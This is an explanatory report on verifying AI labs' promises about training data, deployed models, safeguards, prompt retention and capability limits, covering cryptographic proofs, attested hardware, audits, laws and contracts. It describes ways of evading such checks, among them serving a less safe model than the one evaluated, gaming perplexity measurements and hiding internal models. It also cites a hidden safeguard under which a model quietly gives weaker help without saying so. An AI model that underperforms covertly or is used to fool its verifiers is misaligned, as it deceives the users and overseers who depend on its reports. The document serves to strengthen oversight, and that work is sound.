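*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol for proving what a model was not trained on. The provider starts with a random seed that it can't choose freely, such as one derived from a hash of the dataset. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. If the provider later swaps one document for another, the hash changes, which changes the seed and the data order for the whole run.

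The provider saves checkpoints during training and commits to them. It then gives the verifier a transcript with the data, training code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier confirms that the initial weights and the data order follow from the seed, and retrains a few segments to see whether each leads to the next checkpoint.

Retraining everything would cost as much as the original run, so the protocol adds a cheaper memorization check for the other segments. A model's loss on a text usually drops just after it trains on the text, then partly recovers as training moves on. The verifier computes

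drop = loss at the checkpoint before − loss at the checkpoint after

for documents that the transcript assigns to that segment, and compares the result with the drop for similar documents that the model hasn't seen yet. Suppose the loss falls by 0.01 on the unseen documents. If it falls by 0.08 on the listed ones, the provider probably did train on them. If it also falls by only 0.01 on those, it probably didn't. The verifier only has to run the model over the texts, without training it. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

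The memorization check is good at catching what the paper calls data subtraction, where the provider lists data it didn't use. This might matter to a regulator if a provider skipped safety examples it claimed to have trained on. A customer worries about data addition, where the provider uses data it didn't list. The check can't test for unlisted text that the verifier doesn't have. A customer could give the verifier its own contract to test at every checkpoint, which should be more sensitive than testing only the finished model. But if the provider trained on a summary of the contract or an exercise based on it, the contract might show no visible drop in loss.

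Retraining can reveal an addition because the extra data pushes the weights away from where the listed data would take them, but only if the verifier retrains a segment where data was added. If a run has 1,000 segments and the provider added data in three of them, a verifier that retrains ten at random has about a 3% chance of picking at least one of the three. For a 95% chance, it would have to retrain about 630 segments. Even if it picks the right segment, a few extra documents may change the weights by less than the tolerance.

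The protocol also covers training only up to the last checkpoint in the transcript. A provider could pass every check and then fine-tune the model on customers' prompts before releasing it. To rule this out, the customer needs a hash of the final checkpoint the verifier checked, plus attestation or a proof of inference showing that the served weights match it.

### Proofs and attested hardware

The verifier in this protocol sees the provider's data and weights, which few providers would hand over. A zero-knowledge proof of training would let the provider keep both secret while proving that it carried out each training step correctly on committed data. Producing this proof takes much more computation than producing a proof of inference, because it must also cover the backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight, and the update itself, at every training step.

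*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reviews earlier systems. zkDL proved the training of image networks with tens of millions of parameters. VeriLoRA proved LoRA fine-tuning of a 13-billion-parameter model, one small batch at a time, and took about 250 seconds per step on an A100 GPU. At that speed, proving a 1,000-step fine-tuning job would take about 69 hours. Training a frontier model takes millions of steps and updates all its weights, rather than the small added set that LoRA trains.

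The paper also cites an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, so a $100 million training run would cost around $50 trillion to prove.

Attested training would take far less computation. A TEE could measure the training program, hash every file the program reads and sign a report that links these hashes to the hash of the finished weights. If the program's source code is public and allows no other inputs, the report also shows that the list of files is complete, at least for that run. An auditor would still have to check where the starting weights came from, because a model fine-tuned on a dataset without customer data may have learned from such data earlier.

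Attested training has the same weaknesses as attested inference, including that the machines' owner can forge reports. Frontier training also runs on thousands of chips, and the attestation would have to cover all of them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of companies control the designs of the necessary chips, which makes the chips a poor foundation for an agreement between rival countries. They estimate that hardware built specifically for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

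### A 2026 design for frontier training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed to avoid most of the cost by proving only randomly chosen parts of a run. Before training, the provider publishes

h = H( H(architecture) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ MerkleRoot(initial weights) )

This combined hash binds the provider to all three without revealing them. At every step, the GPUs also compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer, and the provider links the roots into a chain of hashes.

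A provider could in principle invent a consistent set of such hashes for a run that never took place. To guard against this, the design has an auditor install devices on the cables between the servers to record hashes of the data that passes through. A less secure version relies on network cards with attested software.

The auditor signs the end of the hash chain before revealing which steps it wants to check, so the provider can't prepare those steps in advance. For each chosen step, the provider loads the stored weights, repeats the step and feeds the intermediate values to a proof program. The program checks that the values match the earlier commitments and the observed network traffic, and tests a random sample of the arithmetic. Unlike the earlier systems, it works with the floating-point numbers that GPUs use.

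All of this requires the repeated step to match the original bit for bit. On a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and eight H100s, making the GPUs this consistent slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. Storage is a smaller problem. One copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 810 gigabytes, so the last 100 steps fit in 81 terabytes. The paper estimates a total overhead of $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run, not counting the work of producing the proofs.

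These are estimates for a system that nobody has built. The paper estimates that a proof of concept would take about 36 months, and it lists thirteen open problems. The design covers only pre-training of dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning after pre-training, runs spread over several data centers, and traffic between the GPUs inside one server.

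If it worked, the auditor would have good evidence that the committed dataset, starting weights and architecture produced the run that the devices observed. Its immediate use would be checking how much computing a provider had used, which the EU's AI Act treats as a sign of systemic risk. It would be harder to show a customer that a particular document was not used, because a provider could slip one unlisted document into an existing batch without the extra network traffic that an extra training step would produce. If that affected one step in a million and the auditor checked 3,000 steps, the chance of catching it would be about 0.3%.

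The commitment also doesn't reveal what is in the dataset. The provider might prove that every document on the list passed a filter, such as one that blocks exact passages from customers' files, but a paraphrase would still get through. A provider that used customers' ratings would probably do so after pre-training, in the stage the design doesn't yet cover.

### Deleting data from a trained model

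Deleting a conversation from a provider's storage doesn't change models already trained on it. In an announcement about its consumer terms, Anthropic promises that a deleted conversation "will not be used for future model training". This promise doesn't cover training that has already happened.

Some developers try to remove a text's influence from the weights, which researchers call unlearning. The most reliable way is to retrain the model without the text. Methods that need less compute adjust the existing weights until the model behaves as though it had not been trained on the text. In either case, the provider is making a claim about what it did not train on. To confirm that a retrained model is free of the text, an auditor again needs a complete list of the training data, including summaries and synthetic examples derived from the text.

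Testing the adjusted model doesn't settle the question either, because extraction and membership tests often find nothing even when a model did train on a document.

The forgeries by Thudi and colleagues also make it harder to verify that a model has unlearned a text. If a provider trained a model on the text but can construct a plausible training record that omits it, the provider can claim to have unlearned the text without changing any weights. Thudi and colleagues argue that auditors should check the procedure the provider followed, not the final weights.

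Deletion also limits the replay methods, because an auditor can't repeat a training step if the provider has destroyed one of the documents used in it. The provider can keep the document's hash to show that something was there, but the auditor can't recompute the step from the hash.

### What the law makes providers publish

Most customers will never see a training transcript, but two laws now require developers to publish some information about their training data. The EU's AI Act calls for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train a general-purpose model, and the European Commission published a template for it in July 2025. Providers have to name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. For private datasets, a general description can be enough. Providers report the amount of text as one of three ranges, and the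 middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

The template also requires the provider to say whether it trained on users' interactions with its models or its other services, and whether it used synthetic data. The disclosure about user interactions is closest to a business customer's concern, but a provider that trains on consumer chats would truthfully answer yes whether or not it had kept its separate promise to API customers.

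Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to disclose a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must include, among other things, the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also disclose whether they used synthetic data.

Neither document would let a customer look up a particular file, and neither comes with evidence. According to the AI Act's recitals, the EU's AI Office should monitor whether providers publish the summary, but not check the training data work by work. AB 2013 doesn't provide for an audit. Customers therefore have to take the provider's word that either document is complete. A published summary is still useful if other evidence turns up later, because a leaked file list or a whistleblower could show that the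 provider had made a false public statement.

### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes proof

A dispute in September 2026 was about this kind of claim. On September 8, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying closely related equations using several AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex.

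*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Buckmaster said the pair had put unpublished drafts into Codex. He had asked OpenAI whether it trained on those sessions and at first got no answer. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that neither the company's researchers nor its AI agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It adds that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its models benefited from de-identified data "derived from" the pair's use of its products, but considers this unlikely. The statement doesn't mention Codex or drafts, although some people took this caveat as an admission about the Codex drafts. "Derived" data could be anything from a summary to a rating.

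OpenAI could support the first claim with access logs, because it concerns an effort that began on September 1 and reached a solution on September 5. The second claim covers everything that went into the model, and perhaps into earlier models that helped train it. If OpenAI had removed the names from its usage data, it may have had no way to trace the pair's contribution.

OpenAI also points out that the proofs differ significantly. On the related Euler equations, the pair solved a version with an outside force acting on the fluid, while OpenAI's agents solved one without. This is decent evidence that the agents didn't copy the drafts, but the model could still have benefited indirectly. If experts' sessions had helped make it better at mathematics, it could well have found its own proof.

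A few days later, OpenAI sounded more certain. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes a statement to the Australian broadcaster ABC that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. theHigherGeometer asked about the work from before those two months, and how OpenAI could now rule out an influence that it couldn't rule out earlier.

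The two statements can both be true. The later one covers only one of the two mathematicians, one product and two months. Those months include mid-August, when the pair obtained their Euler result, but their project had been running for much longer. In the quoted statement, OpenAI doesn't explain why it is certain. One possible reason is that the company had fixed its training data before the two months began, which would rule out newer prompts. A dated hash of the dataset would be good evidence of that. But OpenAI had been training the model since August 28 and continued during the project, so an auditor would also have to confirm that no newer data had been added.

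It isn't clear that training on the drafts would have broken a promise. OpenAI's promise covers business customers, but users of personal accounts have to opt out of training, as Mills (2026) notes in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which kind of account the pair used or whether they had opted out.

### Anthropic's stored prompts

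Anthropic's dispute with its business customers was about data storage rather than training. *Anthropic Allows Enterprise Customers Own Storage of AI Data* reports that the company announced on June 9, 2026, that it would keep all queries and answers from Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability for at least 30 days. Anthropic said the purpose was to detect new kinds of cyberattack. After customers objected, it said it planned to keep the 30-day rule but hold the data in the customers' own cloud storage.

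The change would make one kind of misuse harder, because Anthropic would have no archive of its own that someone could later use for training. The customer might also be able to log each time Anthropic read the stored files. But the prompts would still pass through Anthropic's servers on their way to the model, and the customer couldn't tell from its own storage whether another copy existed.

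## Which commitments by leading AI labs can these methods check?

Labs also make promises that extend beyond any one customer's requests. They publish safety results under a model's name, describe its safeguards, and say how they will handle prompts and retired models.

Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" behind a model ID, so a customer may reasonably expect to be using the model whose test results Anthropic published. OpenAI has a page titled *Our commitment to zero data retention*. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organization Forethought, reports that when a request about developing frontier models triggers a classifier, Claude Fable 5 now visibly hands it to Claude Opus 4.8. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company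 exists. The newest promise is still only a proposal by OpenAI that labs agree on limits to their models' capabilities.

| Commitment | Method that could reach it | Cooperation needed | What would stay unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed model is the one evaluated | Attestation or a proof of inference, matched to a hash in the evaluation report | Developer and evaluator | That the prompts, filters and routing are the same too |
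| Prompts are not retained | Attestation of a server that stores nothing | Developer, with published code | That no copy exists outside that server |
| Stated safeguards are active | Attestation of the filter, or test requests it should block | Developer for attestation, nobody for test requests | That every request goes through the filter |
| Old weights are preserved | A new proof of inference from the old model | Developer, at every check | That the developer will keep them |
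| Capability limits are respected | Attested or proved measurements of each model | Developer and an auditor with inside access | That the lab has no other model |

### Linking an evaluation to the deployed model

Suppose an evaluator tests a model in March, and a customer wants to know in June whether the results apply to the model they are using. Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim "bound" if people can still tell which system it describes, and "unbound" if they can't. An unbound claim may be true of the system the evaluator tested. But a regulator who relies on it has to either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every answer as coming from an uncertified system.

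xAI's Grok reportedly generated sexualized images of minors in late 2025. The European Commission opened proceedings, and US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. It is still unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

An evaluator can prevent much of this confusion by recording a hash of the weights it tested. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe how a developer can do this without showing anyone the weights W. It runs the model on a benchmark and produces a zero-knowledge proof for each answer. Every proof contains the hash H(W), so anyone can confirm that the same weights produced all the answers. The developer then publishes

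(Π, H(W), score)

where Π is a combined proof that the answers are genuine and that the score follows from them.

Say the model gets 870 of 1,000 questions right and its hash begins with 7c1e. A customer who later gets an answer to a prompt can challenge the developer to prove that the weights with that hash produce that answer. South and colleagues describe a "Volkswagen scenario", named after the carmaker whose engines ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. In it, a developer trains a model to be safer at some cost in performance, publishes its safety scores, and then serves the version without the safety training. That developer would fail the challenge, because the served weights have a different hash.

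The developer can publish a proof for each answer or only a proof of the final score. Outsiders can use the individual answers to check things the benchmark's designers didn't measure, such as whether a face-recognition model makes more mistakes with some groups of people, but a competitor could also use them to train a copy of the model. Proving only the score keeps the answers private but takes more computation.

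The largest language model in the experiments had 250,000 parameters, and proving a single token took 46 minutes. Proofs have since become fast enough for real evaluations. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could prove 1,000 short benchmark answers from a 400-billion-parameter model in about 2.6 hours. A developer has to do this only once per evaluation, so the large amount of computation proofs require matters much less here than for daily traffic.

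South and colleagues point out two weaknesses. First, a developer could train a model to do well on a known benchmark and then faithfully serve that model, and every proof would be valid. An evaluator can make this harder by keeping its questions secret and publishing only their hash. Second, a proof made after a challenge shows that the committed model can produce the answer, but not that it did so at the time. This hardly matters if the model always picks its most likely token. If it samples, a cheaper model's answer could be one of the many it might give, so the proof also has to cover a random seed that the provider couldn't choose afterwards.

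### Audits inside trusted hardware

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use TEEs to link audits to deployed models. They assume the developer won't show the auditor its weights and the auditor won't show the developer its test questions.

Both sides check the attestation of the same TEE, then encrypt their secrets for it. The TEE runs the test, releases only the overall result, and signs a statement containing that result and the hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. When the developer later starts a server, the TEE there looks up the statement and stops if the weights have a different hash. It also signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result. A customer who receives a harmful answer can therefore show a regulator which audit that model had passed.

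The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's cloud, on ordinary processors rather than GPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for a GPU server without a TEE. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much, although the ratio in its text is 21.7. Most of the difference comes from the lack of a GPU, since the same number of processor cores without a TEE cost $2.61. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with attestation could reduce the overhead to about five times.

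The protocol also lets an auditor test a smaller version of the model on sale. A TEE quantizes the original weights and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. This proves where the smaller version came from, but it doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the prototype's tests, the 4-bit model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the 16-bit model scored 58.9%, partly because the two runs used different context sizes. A customer should look for an audit of the version it will use.

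### Same weights, different safeguards

Safety results usually depend on more than the weights. Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's filter blocks 95 of 100 dangerous requests. After customers complain about false alarms, the developer makes the filter less strict, and it now blocks 60. The hash of the weights hasn't changed, so every check passes, but the published result no longer describes the product. Removing a safety instruction from the system prompt could have the same effect.

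Even if the evaluated system doesn't change, a developer could route the evaluator's accounts to it and some customers' requests to another model. The evaluator would receive valid proofs for all its requests. Only customers who challenge a random sample of their own answers would have a fair chance of noticing.

Forethought argues that such changes are far easier to hide than changes to a model's training, because companies can introduce and withdraw them quickly and apply them to very few people. A company could, for example, make a model less honest only with members of one political party. Forethought's main example is the hidden safeguard that Anthropic first planned for Fable 5. Claude's Constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, says that Claude should help as well as it can or "make any ways in which it is failing to do so clear". The safeguard plausibly contradicted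 this, even though Anthropic hadn't changed what it trained Claude to do. Forethought wants companies to publish "system specs" covering the whole service and to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind. Outsiders couldn't verify such a pledge, but an employee who discovered a violation would have a clear reason to report it.

A wider commitment would make some of these changes detectable. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a proof system in which one published value covers the weights, their numerical format, the hidden prompts and the sampling rule. The provider can keep its system prompt secret but can't change it without publishing a new value. An evaluator who had read the prompt could tell customers which value corresponds to it.

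Song's system has large gaps, some deliberate. It does not cover external filters, although a provider could commit to a filter separately, as a second model. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the limits from half to a tenth requires about 6.6 times as much proving work. The largest model for which Song proved a complete reply has four billion parameters, and that test checked very few samples.

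A provider that published one hash for its entire system would have to change it after every small update. An evaluator would do better to record separate hashes for the weights, prompt, filter and settings. If only the filter's hash changed, the evaluator could repeat the tests that depend on the filter and keep the results from tests of the model alone.

Customers can check a filter without any hash by sending requests that it should block. If the filter blocks none of them, it is not working as described. If it blocks them all, it may still miss other requests or may not be switched on for every customer. Customers who send many dangerous requests also risk losing their accounts.

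### Deleted prompts and preserved weights

In the system Schnabl and colleagues designed, each user's session runs on a fresh virtual machine with empty memory and no permanent storage. A customer who can inspect the attested code has good evidence that the machine doesn't keep the prompt. That evidence doesn't cover copies made elsewhere, such as in a separate safety system that receives the same text.

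Promises to delete prompts also conflict with the right to challenge answers later. A provider can't prove how it produced an answer if it has destroyed the prompt. The customer can solve part of this by keeping the prompt and answer and sending them with the challenge. But the provider would still need any hidden instructions and random seeds it used, so the two sides have to agree before the first request on what each will keep.

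A developer can more easily show that it still has an old model. Before retiring the model, it publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. Once a year, an auditor picks a new prompt and the developer proves how the old model responds, which it couldn't do without the weights. With a mixture-of-experts model, the auditor would need enough different prompts to reach every subnetwork. These proofs don't show that the developer has a second copy, or that it won't delete the first one the next day.

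### Models that customers never use

Methods that check a customer's answers work only on models that customers can use. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model. A business that tested OpenAI's API every hour that month could have correctly found that the API had not changed, without detecting the internal model.

This matters most for limits on capability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed such limits on November 30. Labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower for models that predict text better.

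Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that using it as the measure would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text.

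These methods could check the measurement itself. An auditor could put a secret text into a TEE, as in an attestable audit, and get back a signed perplexity figure for weights with a specific hash. A lab could also prove the figure without trusted hardware.

A correct figure can still be misleading. Suppose a model gives the right next token a probability of 0.9 and one wrong token 0.1. If the lab builds a temperature of 2 into the model, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The loss rises from 0.105 to 0.288, so the model looks worse at prediction. But it still ranks the right token first and would give the same answers at temperature 0. A lab that wanted to appear below a limit could submit this version for measurement and use the original internally.

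The lab could also fail to mention its best model. An auditor could measure ten models correctly and still not know about an eleventh. To rule out a hidden model, the auditor would have to account for how the lab used its computers. If a lab has 100,000 GPUs and its records account for 97% of their time, the rest equals 3,000 GPUs working full time. The auditor would also need to know that the lab isn't renting others.

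Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify "AI pacing requirements". *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions two research groups that have discussed extending zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of computation used in training. Either kind of proof could help an auditor check what a lab has declared, but someone would still have to look for anything the lab left out.

### Hardware, cryptography or auditors

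Researchers disagree about how to let outsiders test more of what labs promise. Cai and colleagues favor hardware attestation, mainly because it gives much stronger evidence than tests on text and has low enough overhead to use on every request. According to Song, they measured a 2.9% loss of throughput on an H100 handling 64 requests at once, and 15.4% with one request at a time. But the owner of the machine may be able to forge the attestation, and a leading lab often controls the machines that serve its models. Song adds that this approach ties customers to particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

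Ristea and Mavroudis propose combining attestation with behavioral tests. They would use attestation for high-stakes decisions, such as whether a certified model is still in use, and tests to monitor the service between audits. Testers can start without the provider's permission. They would publish some prompts so that others could repeat the tests, and keep a second, changing set private. If a provider tuned its system to pass the public prompts, the private ones might still reveal a change.

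But both methods can fail against a determined developer who controls the attestation hardware and tunes the model's answers to the test prompts. Together, they are much better at catching careless changes, which are probably more common.

FlashProve's developers favor cryptographic proof because a customer needs to trust neither the provider nor a chip maker. The main objection is still the cost. FlashProve's integer arithmetic can also leave an honest provider unable to prove a genuine answer. Song adds that such a failure can leak information, because whether a proof succeeds depends on the model's hidden values. FlashProve-Next avoids integer arithmetic by checking that each sampled step falls within the normal range of rounding errors, but so far it has done this only on much smaller models.

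*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of leading labs' safety and security practices. An auditor with inside access, unlike someone using an API, can read deletion logs, question employees and examine models that no customer can reach. But customers would have to trust the auditor's competence and independence, and the auditor would depend on the lab for access. An audit also covers a limited period. Its findings would stay useful for longer if the auditor published hashes of what it examined, which customers could compare with later attestations or proofs.

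### What the law adds

Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor already inside the company could compare the evaluated weights with the deployed ones and look for internal models. Whether customers learn anything depends on the audit's scope and how much of the report becomes public.

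California and New York rely more on disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) explains that since January 2026, California has required published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Outsiders can compare what a published framework says about safeguards with later events. But a developer that served an 8-bit model under a 16-bit model's name would probably not have to report it as a critical safety incident.

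Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026). It can restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to check claims about safeguards and about which model the provider tested. However, Ristea and Mavroudis warn that the AI Act assumes an audit stays informative until someone declares a change, and that this assumption isn't safe when providers update their systems without changing the model's name. The Commission could reduce this problem by requiring hashes whenever it evaluates a model.

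The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closest to covering the promises that customers rely on. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency is investigating possible consumer protection violations and has sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which in principle also covers false statements about which model answers or whether a company keeps prompts. A subpoena can obtain emails and server logs, which no technical test can. But the subpoenas don't establish that either company broke a promise, and the agency can't check each customer's requests.

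### What to ask for in a contract

A large customer can negotiate for evidence that the law doesn't entitle it to. The most useful contract clause defines exactly what the provider will serve under the model's name. It should specify the version, numerical precision and any fallback models, and require notice before the provider changes the system prompt, filters or routing. The provider should also promise that the model field in each response is accurate. A customer who later finds a mismatch can then cite a breach of contract without having to prove what the provider intended.

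The contract can also require a hash of the weights that matches the one in the evaluation report, and an attestation that the customer can check with its own software. This is realistic for some models. Tinfoil (2026), which sells inference, says its Modelwrap system publishes a commitment to the weights and lets customers verify it on each request. It also says it hasn't seen another inference provider offer a guarantee this strong.

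A developer that won't provide attestations may still accept challenges. Each month, the customer would pick some past answers at random, and the developer would have to prove them or let an independent auditor replay them. The contract should set a deadline and count a missing reply as a failure. It should also say who stores the records, so that the developer can't use its deletion policy as an excuse.

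South and colleagues suggest that customers could pay for challenges and receive a reward when one fails, under the ordinary terms of service. To break even on average, the customer needs a reward of

c / q

where c is the price of a challenge and q is the share of answers that would fail. If a challenge costs one cent and the provider diverts 1% of requests, the reward has to be at least $1. If it diverts 0.1%, the reward has to be $10. Even a refund of one month's fees would usually be far more than this, and would give the provider a better reason not to cheat.

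A customer should ask the provider for a list of every system that stores its prompts, including those used for safety reviews, with the retention period for each and a right to inspect the access logs. It should also ask the provider not to train on the customer's data or on summaries, ratings and synthetic examples derived from it. These clauses give an auditor or a court something definite to check, though they don't make a violation easier to detect from outside.

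Small customers rarely get to negotiate any of this, but they can save dated copies of the provider's public promises alongside their own request logs. If the provider turns out to have broken a promise, those copies will show what it told customers at the time.
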